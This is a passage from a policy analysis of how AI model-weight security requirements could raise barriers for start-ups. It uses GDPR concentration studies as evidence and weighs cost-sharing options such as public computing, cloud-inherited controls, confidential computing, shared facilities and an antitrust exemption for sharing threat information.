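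The defence rules suggest that detailed requirements are only a partial solution. The list of 110 requirements tells a small contractor fairly well what it has to do, but it still has to pay for the work. Mitch and colleagues report that many companies, particularly start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, describe the rules as a significant barrier to entry. A list saves a small firm some planning and legal advice, but for AI these would be a small part of the cost of meeting SL3 or above.

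Mitch and colleagues sketch a law with three tiers based on training computation to show how proportionality might work for AI. The table adds the cost of such training at the price used for SB 1047, $100 million for 10^26 FLOP.

| Training computation | Training cost | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $100 million | A plan to stop state attackers, regular audits, break-in tests by government specialists |
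| 10^23 to 10^26 FLOP | $100,000 to $100 million | Baseline controls, a security plan, yearly audits |
| Under 10^23 FLOP | Under $100,000 | Registration, baseline controls, self-certification |

These tiers are less proportional than they look. Mitch and colleagues suggest that the baseline controls, which apply in every tier, could roughly match SL3. If a developer spent $100,000 on training a model, the smallest SL3 team would cost 96 times that amount. That developer would also fall in the same middle tier as one that spent nearly $100 million. The law would cover only "high-risk" models, which might exclude most cheap ones, but the bottom tier has no lower limit. Mitch and colleagues offer the thresholds only as an illustration, and legislators could solve most of the problem by setting the baseline at SL1 or SL2 for the lower tiers. The sketch would protect small firms from ruinous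 fines by capping them at a share of revenue, such as 2 percent.

Security requirements modelled on those for US defence contractors would apply only to developers that sell to the federal government. A start-up could avoid the cost by not selling to the government, but the requirements would not protect the weights of any developer that chose to do the same.

### Section 1513 and AI contractors

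In Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, Congress directed the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI systems that the department acquires. The secretary must then change contract rules to require companies that develop, deploy, store or host those systems to follow the framework. The text specifically includes model weights (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). The title of a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, *CMMC for AI?* (2026), suggests a comparison with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, the department's existing cybersecurity program for contractors.

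The framework must cover theft, tampering, insiders and supply chains and, as far as possible, extend existing schemes such as CMMC. Congress wants the framework's strictest requirements to protect the most capable systems about as well as the government protects its own national security systems. That would probably go well beyond the 110 requirements, and perhaps beyond SL3.

Section 1513 does not exempt small companies, but security must be proportionate to the harm that theft or tampering could do, and the requirements should fit the particular work a contractor does. A company that adapts a modest model for sorting maintenance records should therefore face much lighter rules than one that supplies a frontier model. The secretary must also weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development. The text does not mention competition or small businesses. However, the Senate committee's version of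 the wider bill also ordered a report on how small businesses were coping with CMMC (Friedman, 2025, *Senate policy bill orders cyber framework for AI procurement*).

A start-up with a capable model would base its decision on how much defence work it could win. If the framework required something like SL3, a contract worth $10 million a year would barely pay for the $9.6 million team. The start-up would accept only if it expected larger contracts later or other customers wanted the same security. A leading laboratory that already had such a team could bid for the same contract at little extra cost.

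The department had to update the congressional defence committees by 16 June 2026, 180 days after the law passed. Neither the update nor a framework seems to be public as of early December, and section 1513 sets no deadline for finishing the framework. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* describes a companion provision that requires a department-wide AI security policy and called for a report by 31 August.

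CMMC's contract requirements began six years after the programme was announced, and its design changed substantially in that time. A similar delay would leave AI start-ups unsure for years what security they will need. To estimate the cost of the new contract rule, officials will have to choose a baseline. If they again assume that companies have already paid to meet the 110 requirements, their estimate will leave out much of what a company new to defence would have to spend.

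## Europe's data protection law and market concentration

A company can avoid the American defence rules by giving up defence work, but few firms in Europe could avoid the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. It began to apply to nearly all of them on the same day, 25 May 2018, so economists could compare markets just before and after that date, or European firms with similar American ones. The GDPR has nothing to do with model weights, but critics of AI rules often cite it, mainly because its effects on competition are unusually well measured.

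### A law without a size threshold

The GDPR governs how firms collect, store and share personal data, including the identifiers that websites use to recognise visitors. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) estimates that it affects more than 20 million firms. Firms must keep records of how they use data, answer requests to see or delete it, and report breaches. Regulators can fine them up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and they fine small firms too. A quarter of the 1,730 published fines that Demirer and colleagues collected were below €2,000.

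The law also requires "appropriate technical and organizational measures" to keep data secure. This duty is the part of the law closest to a weight-security requirement, since it sets a goal and leaves the means to the firm. But economists have measured only the effects of the law as a whole, so nobody knows how much the security duty contributed.

R Street uses the GDPR to argue that regulation can create monopolies. It cites a 17 percent rise in concentration among website suppliers within a week, and a 12 percent fall in profits at small IT firms, compared with 4.6 percent at large ones. The 17 percent figure is correct, but R Street leaves out what happened over the following months.

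### Websites dropped their smaller suppliers

Most websites rely on outside companies, or vendors, to sell advertising space, count visitors or host videos. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, recorded which vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used. They scanned the sites 14 times between May and December 2018, through a connection that appeared to be in France. One week after the law took effect, the average site used 12.4 vendors, down from 14.5, and sites were more likely to keep the largest vendors.

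The usual measure of concentration, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, is the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. A market split equally among four firms scores 2,500, and a monopoly scores 10,000.

| Vendors | Index before the GDPR | Change after one week | Change after 27 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 146 | +17.3% | +0.6% |
| Advertising | 348 | +25.3% | +6.3% |
| Hosting | 1,892 | +2.3% | −1.5% |
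| Audience measurement | 4,116 | +5.8% | −0.2% |
| Social media | 4,251 | +3.8% | −3.6% |

The 17 percent rise in concentration amounts to only 25 points. That figure also combines all vendors into one market, although a company that hosts videos does not compete with one that counts visitors. Figures for the separate markets are more informative. In a week, concentration rose by 239 points in audience measurement and 161 in social media. By comparison, American regulators examine mergers that add about 100 points.

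Google and Facebook account for all of the overall increase in concentration. Without them, concentration among the remaining vendors fell by 6.2 percent. Sites that used both Google's advertising service and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9 percent of the time. Both companies lost customers, but their market shares grew because smaller vendors lost even more. The share of sites using Facebook, for example, fell from 49.8 to 45.0 percent.

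By the end of 2018, overall concentration had returned to its starting level, and among the four largest vendor categories only advertising remained more concentrated. Weak enforcement may partly explain the reversal. Regulators criticised the industry but did not fine anyone in it until December 2020, so websites that had dropped vendors as a precaution could restore them at little risk.

The recovery may also hide a lasting effect, because Johnson and colleagues had no control group of unaffected sites. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024) used one. The average number of trackers on a publisher's site rose from 16.6 in the year before the law to 22.8 in the period after it, up to the end of 2019. In the control group, it rose from 9.3 to 19.4. Tracking was growing anyway, and the law seems to have slowed that growth. Concentration might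 likewise have fallen during 2018 without the law, but no study with a control group seems to have tested that.

Other evidence on concentration is mixed. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) found that the same few tracking companies had about as much reach in British mobile apps after GDPR as before. But small websites seem to have suffered for longer than small vendors. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) estimates that after 18 months the smallest tenth of websites had lost 21 percent of their weekly visits, while the largest tenth had lost 9 percent.

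### Why a uniform consent rule can favour a large firm

Before the GDPR, Campbell, Goldfarb and Tucker's *Privacy Regulation and Market Structure* (2011) showed how a privacy rule that treats all firms alike can keep a newcomer out. In the model, a large website covers all of a user's interests, and a specialist decides whether to enter with better content on a narrow topic. Both earn more from advertising if they can use their visitors' data. The law requires each to ask for consent, which takes the user the same time and effort at either site.

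Let n be the share of the user's interests that the specialist covers, g its advantage in quality, d the user's cost of consenting and F the specialist's cost of entry. Let T and U be the advertising revenue from all of a user's interests, with and without data. The rule keeps out a specialist that would otherwise have entered when

n × g < d and n × U < F < n × T.

The condition on d means that the better content is not worth the trouble of consenting. The condition on F means that the specialist can recover its entry cost only if it uses data.

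Suppose the large site is worth $100 a year to a user, and the specialist is 30 percent better on a fifth of the user's interests. Adding the specialist is worth $6 to the user. If consenting is $10 worth of trouble, the user won't consent to the specialist, which must operate without the user's data. Its advertising brings in $5 instead of $10, while entry costs $7. It would have made $3 without the law but would lose $2 with it, so it doesn't enter. The user still consents to the large site, which is worth far more than $10, and that site earns $50 instead of $40 because it no longer shares the user with the specialist.

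This result arises because consenting is as much trouble for the user with a small service as with a large one. It would be stronger if people trusted large firms more, but it doesn't depend on that. Campbell and colleagues suggest standard consent forms that are easy to understand. In the example, the specialist would enter again once the cost of consenting fell below $6. A specialist that charges for its content could also cut its price to make up for the trouble, so the effect should be strongest where content is free.

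Consent seems to have had little effect on concentration in 2018, however. Johnson and colleagues found that concentration rose by 25 points both among sites that used a consent tool and among sites that did not. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, describes research in which between 0.6 and 11.7 percent of users refused consent. Many sites made refusing difficult or contacted vendors before asking for consent, so consent might have mattered more under strict enforcement.

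The remaining explanation is the websites' own choices. A site that shares data with a careless vendor takes a legal risk, and a well-known vendor may look safer. It may also offer a better product, and Johnson and colleagues cannot fully separate these two reasons for choosing it.

### Apps that left and apps that never appeared

Fixed compliance costs probably mattered more for mobile apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracks 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It concludes that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and cut the entry of new ones by 47.2 percent.

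"GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps" gives different explanations for the exit of existing apps and the fall in new ones. The owner of an existing app knows what it earns and withdraws it if that no longer covers the cost of compliance, so mostly little-used apps leave. The developer of a new app has to guess what it will earn and abandons it if the guess doesn't cover the costs. Because such guesses are often wrong, the law also prevented some apps that would have succeeded. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps.

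Kollnig and Binns object in *Response* (2022) that the research lacks a control condition and a key variable, and probably overstates how many apps left because of the GDPR. The fall in entry is somewhat better supported, because entry also halved on Apple's store, where Google's policies could not have been the cause. But the fall began before the GDPR took effect in May 2018. Developers may have been anticipating the law, as Janßen and colleagues argue, though entry would have fallen in much the same way if the app market had passed its peak.

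Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. These shares may be too low, since the survey reached only developers who were still in business. However, withdrawing an app doesn't necessarily remove a competitor, since a developer who withdraws neglected apps may still compete with another.

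### Data became dearer, especially for small firms

Demirer and colleagues studied a much wider range of businesses, using records from a large cloud provider to compare European firms with American firms in the same industries. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European firms stored 26 percent less data and used 15 percent less computing than the comparison implied. The researchers then estimated how much the cost of data must have risen to explain this change. The average increase was 22.4 percent, but it was 28.6 percent for the smallest fifth of firms and about 14 percent for the largest fifth.

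R Street reports that researchers at MIT found the GDPR to be like a 25 percent tax on smaller companies. If R Street means this research, whose lead author is at MIT, the comparison is misleading, because data is only a small part of firms' costs. In the software industry, the cost of data rose by 28 percent, which raised the combined cost of data and computing by 5.3 percent. Since data and computing make up about 12 percent of a software firm's costs, its total variable costs rose by only 0.6 percent. Total variable costs rose by 0.16 percent in services and 0.08 percent in manufacturing.

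These estimates leave out fixed compliance costs, which are central to the moat argument. A data protection officer's salary, for example, does not depend on how much data a firm stores, so estimates based on storage decisions cannot capture it. The sample also excludes new entrants, because it includes only firms that were already steady customers of the cloud provider before the law.

In the simple fixed-cost calculation, variable costs take the same share of revenue from every firm, but under Europe's data protection law they burden small firms about twice as heavily. Weight security could also burden small firms more heavily if a start-up had to pay more than a large laboratory for each protected chip.

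### Which mechanisms could apply to model weights

Fixed costs could clearly matter under a weight-security requirement, but the results for apps probably exaggerate their effect. A small app may earn less than a lawyer charges to review it, whereas an attempt to reach the AI frontier costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The GDPR also reduced what apps could earn, and 38 percent of developers in the German survey who relied on advertising reported lower revenue. A duty to guard weights doesn't restrict what a developer can sell, unless security measures delay the product or make it worse.

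Success is unpredictable in AI too. A security cost deters the ventures that look least promising to investors, but investors cannot reliably tell which will succeed. If ten start-ups look equally good and the cost stops one, there is a one-in-ten chance that it was the best. The loss to competition could therefore be larger than the venture's modest expected return suggests.

The consent mechanism could not apply to weight security, because developers do not ask users for permission to secure a model's weights. A large developer therefore gains no advantage from having a closer relationship with users.

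Customers' preference for well-known suppliers could have some effect, but probably not on most buyers of AI. A bank that uses a model over the internet never holds the weights and would not normally break a weight-security law if someone stole them, though it might still prefer a famous developer for other reasons. A bank that runs the model on its own machines could be liable, depending on how the law was written. If the law covered only the largest developers' models, the bank might prefer an exempt start-up's model because it would have fewer legal duties.

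However, developers are also customers, and one that is unsure what "adequate" security means may choose the largest cloud provider or the best-known auditor because a regulator is less likely to question the choice. Some of the largest cloud providers, such as Google, build competing models, so an entrant could end up depending on its rivals. The GDPR offers a precedent in the tiny market for privacy compliance vendors, which the law had largely created. By the end of 2018, websites' use of these vendors had more than doubled, and concentration in the market had risen by 56.5 percent.

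### From millions of firms to about a dozen

The GDPR differs from most frontier AI rules mainly in who has to comply. It imposed new costs on millions of firms that had never employed a privacy specialist. California's AI law applies in full to only a few companies, which already spend heavily on security, and spares the small firms that the GDPR hurt most. The GDPR is therefore good evidence against applying a strict security standard to every developer, but weak evidence against applying one only to developers above a high revenue threshold. The EU's AI Act falls between the GDPR and California's law because it has a compute threshold but no revenue threshold.

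Websites with a small share of European visitors cut about twice as many vendors as those with mostly European visitors. Johnson and colleagues suspect this is because fines depend on worldwide revenue, so a site with little European business risked a large penalty for a small gain. This result may apply even to rules that cover few companies. The AI Act also ties fines to worldwide turnover, so a foreign developer with few European customers might withdraw from Europe rather than pay for security it would not otherwise need, which would leave European buyers with one fewer supplier.

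Economists will struggle to repeat these studies for weight security. Janßen and colleagues could detect a fall in entry because about 200,000 new apps had been appearing every quarter. Epoch AI counted only twelve developers with models above the AI Act's threshold in 2025. If a security rule stopped a thirteenth from trying to build such a model, researchers could not tell statistically whether the cause was the rule or an ordinary failure to raise money. They would have to ask the founders and investors why they gave up.

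## Shared secure computing for universities and start-ups

A 50-person developer needs as large a security team as one with 480 employees, so meeting RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3) is especially burdensome for the smaller company. Several small developers could split the cost by sharing a guarded building, protected machines and specialists. Universities are a good place to start because they have shared protected computing for years, mostly to guard research data.

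### What security rules cost universities

Universities that handle sensitive federal data have to meet the same NIST SP 800-171 requirements as defence contractors, and many are still working to meet them. In a poll by EDUCAUSE, an association for technology staff in higher education, only a slight majority of respondents said their institution had a formal plan. One respondent wrote that, partly because of the cost, their university had "opted to wait until we are required to meet compliance".

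Good figures on what these requirements cost large and small universities are hard to find. The best comparison by size is for different research-security rules, which require researchers to disclose their other funding and affiliations. COGR, an association of research universities, collected first-year cost estimates from 22 larger institutions and four smaller ones, which had $15 million to $99 million in research spending (COGR 2022). These are its draft averages.

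| First-year cost | Smaller institutions | Larger institutions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| New staff | $47,100 | $140,200 | 3.0 |
| Existing staff's time | $33,300 | $93,800 | 2.8 |
| Information technology | $12,500 | $114,800 | 9.2 |
| Preparation and training | $7,300 | $67,600 | 9.3 |
| Total | $100,200 | $416,400 | 4.2 |

At these averages, a university with $50 million in research spending would pay 0.20 percent of that amount, and one with $500 million would pay 0.08 percent. Technology and training costs rose roughly in line with size, but staff costs only tripled. Weight security costs follow a similar pattern because the security team is the main fixed cost. However, four small institutions are too few to give precise ratios, and a disclosure rule requires much less technology than a data protection rule.

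Few universities have anything like an SL3 team. A speaker at a workshop described in the National Academies' *Assessing Research Security Efforts in Higher Education* (2025) said that Northeastern University has the equivalent of one and a half full-time employees supporting research-security compliance. The smallest SL3 team is 16 times that size.

Campuses keep the cost down by building one secure enclave and charging each project to use it. The University of Miami's *NIST Cybersecurity Framework* lists a price of $25,000 for the first year and $5,000 for each later year for research involving basic federal contract information. A three-year project would pay $35,000, far less than hiring one security specialist would cost. Some organisations serve several campuses. The San Diego Supercomputer Center, for example, has worked with MCNC, a non-profit network operator, to offer secure cloud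 services across North Carolina.

Supercomputers can be shared in this way too. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *NCCS Introduces CITADEL Security Framework* (2021) describes how a national laboratory opened its supercomputers to health records and export-controlled data. Researchers with protected data could use the same machines as everyone else, so they didn't need a separate supercomputer.

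No university group seems to have trained a model that a frontier rule would cover. One of the largest academic models is Apertus, which two Swiss universities and the country's national supercomputing centre released in September 2025. It has 70 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six FLOP per parameter per token, training took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than two-thirds of the EU's threshold. The developers also published the weights, so they no longer needed to protect them from theft. For now, a weight-security law would affect universities mainly when they study other developers' unreleased models.

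### Public computing programmes

The largest American programme for academic AI computing is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched as a pilot in January 2024. It connects researchers with government supercomputers and with computing, data and models from private companies. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* also names start-ups and small businesses among its intended users.

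In September 2026 NSF made the programme permanent and awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to run it. *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot had served about 900 research teams and educators by then. The award pays for coordination, a website and user support, not for a large new cluster, and at $7 million a year it would not cover the cost of the smallest SL3 team.

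The UK's AI Research Resource is a group of public supercomputers open to researchers and smaller companies. The largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, cost £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia chips. The British government plans to expand the whole resource twentyfold by 2030.

Neither programme could train a leading model in a reasonable time. Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026) gives NAIRR's capacity as about 3.77 exaFLOPS, or 3.77 × 10^18 operations a second. The table shows how long each system would need if it did nothing else and ran at 35 percent of its capacity, as assumed for Mistral's cluster. The NAIRR estimate also assumes that the capacity figure refers to the 16-bit arithmetic common in training.

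| System | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR, all machines together | 88 days | 2.4 years | 24 years |
| Isambard-AI | 61 days | 1.7 years | 17 years |
| Mistral's cluster | 35 days | 11 months | 9.5 years |

Training the leading models takes about 10^27 FLOP. The table's row for NAIRR is also too favourable, because NAIRR's machines are spread around the country and serve hundreds of teams. If 900 teams shared the capacity equally, each would need more than 200 years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

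More funding is planned, but not on the scale of frontier developers' spending. NSF expects to divide about $100 million among ten regional AI hubs. If a hub got $10 million and spent it all on chips at $40,000 each, it could buy 250, compared with the 3,800 in Mistral's cluster. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) asks for $655 million for all the agency's AI work, not much more than the cost of the $500 million training programme in the earlier example.

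Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* explains that the Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health lead NAIRR Secure, a branch of NAIRR that offers data enclaves and protected computing for research on sensitive data. The Department of Energy supported NAIRR Secure by running Summit, an Oak Ridge supercomputer, past its planned retirement at the end of 2023. OpenMined's *One Year In* mentions a project in which Oak Ridge researchers developed models that write cancer reports without breaking health privacy law.

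This security is meant to keep patients' records private. Many of the same controls would help protect weights, and a model trained on patient records may need protection because it can reveal some of those records. But a health-data enclave does not have to withstand a foreign intelligence service that wants a frontier model, and NAIRR Secure's operators do not claim that it could.

CalCompute, California's proposed public computing cluster, does not exist yet. SB 53 calls for a plan for the cluster, preferably within the University of California. The text, reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform" and staff to run it but sets no security requirements for the cluster. The CalCompute section takes effect only if the state funds it, and the state left CalCompute out of its 2026 budget.

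An independent group then set up a consortium with the approval of the state's Government Operations Agency (StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources*, 2026). The group also asked for donations to fund the report that the law requires (Manifund's *CalCompute framework report research funding*). The report is due on 1 January 2027 and should estimate the cluster's cost and recommend who may use it.

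In November the agency recommended that California own and run CalCompute and let independent researchers use it to test advanced AI systems. That would make security more important, because a cluster that held unreleased weights would be worth attacking. The agency suggested paying for CalCompute with a surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay to independent verifiers. If ten developers each paid $2 million a year in fees, a 10 percent surcharge would raise $2 million a year, about a fifth of the cost of the smallest SL3 team. The surcharge would also take a larger share of smaller developers' revenue, because much of the cost of an audit is fixed.

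### Renting protection from a cloud company

A start-up that wants to compete at the frontier can more realistically share costs through a commercial cloud. Under FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, a company that builds on an approved service can already "inherit" some of that service's controls. The company then relies on protections that the provider runs and an assessor has checked.

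Suppose a start-up with 50 employees plans to train a model on rented chips. It chooses an approved service and gets the provider's list of responsibilities, which assigns each control to the provider, the customer or both. The start-up then writes its own security plan, which refers to the existing approval for the controls that the provider is responsible for. An assessor examines the controls that the start-up runs itself and checks that it has set up the shared ones correctly.

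| Area | What the provider does | What the start-up still does |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Guards, locks and destruction of old drives | Secures its own offices |
| Hardware | Maintains machines and updates their built-in software | Reserves machines that no other customer uses |
| Network | Keeps customers' traffic apart | Decides what may leave its part of the network |
| Encryption | Supplies the tools and protected key storage | Turns encryption on and controls the keys |
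| Access | Runs the login system | Decides who gets an account and removes people who leave |
| Code | Secures the cloud's own software | Reviews all software that touches the weights |
| Staff | Vets the provider's employees | Vets its own |

Renting turns much of the cost in the first three rows from fixed to variable. A small customer may pay more per hour than a large one, but it does not have to hire its own guards.

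FedRAMP approval currently matters only for services that handle government data, so a weight-security law would need to provide for shared computing. Mitch and colleagues describe one possibility, an AI extension of FedRAMP that would approve developers for federal use at a high, medium or low level. A law that covered other developers could also accept a cloud provider's approval as evidence, so that start-ups using the same facility would not each have to pay for an audit of it.

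Inheriting security controls from a cloud company helps least with the measures that distinguish RAND's higher levels. The cloud company can't tell whether a start-up's engineer has debts that a foreign government could exploit, or whether a change to the training code contains a back door. At SL3, the start-up still has to have two people approve code changes, restrict interfaces, and hire people to attack its systems as a test. At SL4, it also has to vet investors and impose waiting periods for code changes, and its provider would probably need to build something more secure than a standard cloud service.

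### Confidential computing

Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or a network, but a computer has to decrypt them to use them. A cloud administrator with enough access might then be able to read them. Confidential computing prevents this by decrypting the weights only inside a part of the hardware that the host's software can't read.

The start-up encrypts its weights before uploading them and keeps the key. When a rented machine starts, its processors produce a signed statement identifying the hardware and the loaded software, a step called attestation. The start-up's key server compares the statement with a list of software the start-up has approved. If they match, the server sends the key through an encrypted connection, and the machine decrypts the weights inside the protected area. If someone has altered the software, the statement changes and the server withholds the key.

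Hardware that gives only approved software access to the model weights lets a start-up trust its cloud provider less, which is especially useful if the provider builds competing models. It does not protect against the start-up's own staff, who decide which software to approve. A flaw in approved software could also leak the weights, because the hardware checks only that the software is the expected version, not that it is safe.

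Current chips are also vulnerable to anyone who can tamper with the machine. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue presented TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing less than $1,000, attached to a server's memory, to extract secret keys and forge attestations. A customer therefore still depends on the provider's guards and technicians. Nevo lists confidential computing and attestation among the technologies the government should help develop, and wants secure components that can withstand advanced physical attacks. Until those exist, confidential computing is good extra protection on rented machines, but a developer worried about attacks by states shouldn't rely on it alone.

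### Sharing one secure facility

Several start-ups could also set up a secure facility together. If n members split its fixed cost F equally, each pays F/n. But one successful break-in may expose all n models.

Let L be what a member loses if someone steals its model, q the yearly chance of theft if it works alone, and p the chance if it joins. Working alone costs F + qL a year on average, and joining costs F/n + pL. Joining is therefore cheaper when

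F × (1 − 1/n) > (p − q) × L.

The left side is the saving, and the right side is the cost of any added risk. The table below applies this comparison to developers with 50 employees each that share an SL3 team, using the earlier assumption of $400,000 per specialist. The last two columns show how much the yearly chance of theft could rise before the added risk cancelled the saving. They use invented amounts for the damage from a theft, with one column assuming a $200 million cost to the developer and the other assuming $2 billion in total, including harm to the public.

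| Members | Size of shared team | Cost per member | Saving per member | Break-even rise in risk, $200 million loss | Break-even rise in risk, $2 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | $4.8 million | $4.8 million | 2.4 points | 0.24 points |
| 4 | 24 | $2.4 million | $7.2 million | 3.6 points | 0.36 points |
| 8 | 24 | $1.2 million | $8.4 million | 4.2 points | 0.42 points |
| 16 | 40 | $1.0 million | $8.6 million | 4.3 points | 0.43 points |

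If eight members shared the team, its cost to a start-up that spends $100 million a year would fall from 9.6 percent of the start-up's budget to 1.2 percent. A university group with a budget of $5 million would still have to spend nearly a quarter of it on the team.

Most of the saving comes from the first few members. Doubling the group from eight to 16 saves each member only another $200,000, partly because RAND's 5 percent rule would require a larger team for 800 employees. If a theft would do $2 billion of damage, a 0.01-percentage-point increase in the risk of theft would cancel out that saving. Sixteen models in one place are a more attractive target than eight, so the group should probably stop well short of 16 members.

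The last two columns also show that start-ups may share too readily. A developer that counts only its own $200 million loss would accept ten times as much extra risk as one that also counted the harm to others. The same problem leads developers to spend too little on security in general. A regulator could reasonably set a higher standard for a shared facility than for a single small developer.

Sharing does not have to raise the risk, though. Eight members could hire a 100-person SL4 team for $5 million each, about half what each would pay for its own SL3 team. They could also keep their models on separate machines with separate keys, so an intruder who reached one model would have to start again to reach another.

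Sharing a facility makes thefts less frequent but larger, even if the chance of a break-in stays the same. Suppose that chance is 2 percent a year, both for each of eight developers with separate facilities and for one shared facility where a break-in exposes all eight models. Thieves take an average of 0.16 models a year in both cases. The chance that at least one model is stolen in a year is about 15 percent with separate facilities, assuming the break-ins are unrelated, and 2 percent with a shared one. If the eight models are much alike, a thief gains little from the last seven, so sharing is safer for the public. If each has a different dangerous ability, losing all of them at once could be much worse.

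The table assumes that members can share the whole team. If they could share only half of it because the rest had to work with each member's own code and staff, eight members would pay $5.4 million each. Each member's saving would fall to $4.2 million, and the increases in risk at which members break even would halve.

### Dependence on companies that build rival models

Sharing secure computing through commercial clouds may move the concentration elsewhere, because start-ups would depend on competitors or competitors' investors. Google and Microsoft build their own models. Microsoft also owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic.

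The public programmes also depend on large companies. GovExec (2026) lists Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among NAIRR's private partners. Their contributions help researchers who could not otherwise afford the computing. But a partner could stop contributing, and researchers who learn to use one company's tools may keep buying them later.

Confidential computing prevents a provider from directly reading a tenant's weights, but it doesn't stop the provider from raising prices or giving its own teams the newest chips first. For a start-up that spends $300 million a year on rented computing, a 10 percent price increase would cost $30 million, about three times the cost of the smallest SL3 team. A security rule that narrowed the choice of providers could therefore hurt entrants more by raising the price of computing than by adding security costs.

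Inherited controls can also make it harder for a start-up to switch cloud providers. The start-up can copy its weights to another cloud fairly quickly, but its security plan refers to the old provider's approval, so it has to rewrite the plan, set up the shared controls again and pay for another assessment. Regulators could make switching easier by requiring providers to describe their controls in the same format.

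Critics said that the security conditions in the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 favoured the largest cloud providers. The rule limited exports of AI chips to most countries but allowed approved companies to build data centres abroad without a separate licence for each shipment. To be approved, a company had to meet FedRAMP's highest standard and other conditions on physical security, staff and suppliers. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle already offered services that met the FedRAMP standard, while a smaller provider would have had to meet it first.

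A limit on location also favoured large providers. Companies with the broadest approval could put no more than 7 percent of their AI computing in any one country outside a group of close allies. A provider with two million chips could have put 140,000 in such a country, enough for a very large data centre. A provider with 20,000 chips and the same approval could have put only 1,400 there, which might be too few to justify a secure building.

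The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, so its effect on the cloud market is unknown. The rule was also an export control, and its conditions would not have affected a start-up that trained its model in the United States. A domestic weight-security law could have a similar effect if it accepted only the most demanding cloud certificate. It would do less harm if smaller providers, especially specialist clouds that do not build frontier models, could qualify by passing an equivalent test.

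### Government testing and vetting

Some security services are difficult to buy at any price. Private companies can hire people to test their systems by attacking them, but those people can't use all of an intelligence agency's methods or see its files on foreign spies. Mitch and colleagues suggest giving AI developers more access to government penetration testing and staff vetting. They expect this voluntary cooperation to improve security only in particular areas, but it would impose no burden on developers.

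Nevo proposes quarterly exercises in which the National Security Agency, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems, using secret software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' passwords. Other agencies would develop a screening process for staff with access to sensitive systems. Small-business grants could help pay to transfer the government's anti-tampering technology to commercial hardware. Free services like these would help a new developer more than an established one, because they replace a mostly fixed cost.

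But the agencies have few people who can do this work, and they would probably test the most valuable models first. If they could run 20 exercises a year, testing the five leading laboratories every quarter would take up all 20. A start-up would still have to pay for private testers, while its largest competitors got better ones for free. Reserving a few places for smaller developers with capable models would avoid this.

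Nevo's prototype secure facilities could also house models in an emergency, when they turn out after training to need much stronger protection than expected. If a start-up found that its model was good at designing weapons, it could move the model there instead of having to delete it or build its own facility.

### An antitrust exemption for sharing threat information

Developers that cooperate on security may worry about breaking antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. An article in Just Security argues that this fear is a central reason AI companies don't cooperate more to reduce security risks. Antitrust law is probably less of an obstacle to cooperation against ordinary hacking. ArcaMax reports that a 2015 law already lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability, though Congress has had trouble agreeing on a long-term renewal.

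In July 2026, Republican Senator Jim Banks and Democratic Senator Adam Schiff introduced a bill that would create a broader exemption for AI, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides lead the effort in the House. Congress had not passed the bill by early December.

The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) says that the bill would let companies share information and help each other with risks such as theft and distillation. They would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before any coordinated action. A company that was sued would have to prove that the antitrust exemption applied. Price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts would remain illegal.

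The exemption could help small developers considerably. If a large laboratory found a flaw that attackers were using to reach model weights, it could warn a start-up that lacked the staff to find the flaw itself. Because the bill also covers assistance, the laboratory could presumably lend its specialists during an attack. But the exemption only removes a legal risk and doesn't oblige large developers to include anyone else, so they might share warnings only with one another. Coordinated action would also require lawyers to prepare the notice and keep evidence of good faith, which is another mostly fixed cost.

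The bill may do less for start-ups that want to build a secure facility together. The exemption in a similar amendment, filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June, does not permit "exchanges of price or cost information". Members of a shared facility would have to discuss at least some costs to divide them. Ordinary antitrust law often allows competitors to run a joint project that saves money, as long as they do not use it to coordinate prices, so the start-ups could probably go ahead without the exemption. They would need legal advice first, but that advice would be much cheaper if the bill expressly allowed small developers to share security costs.
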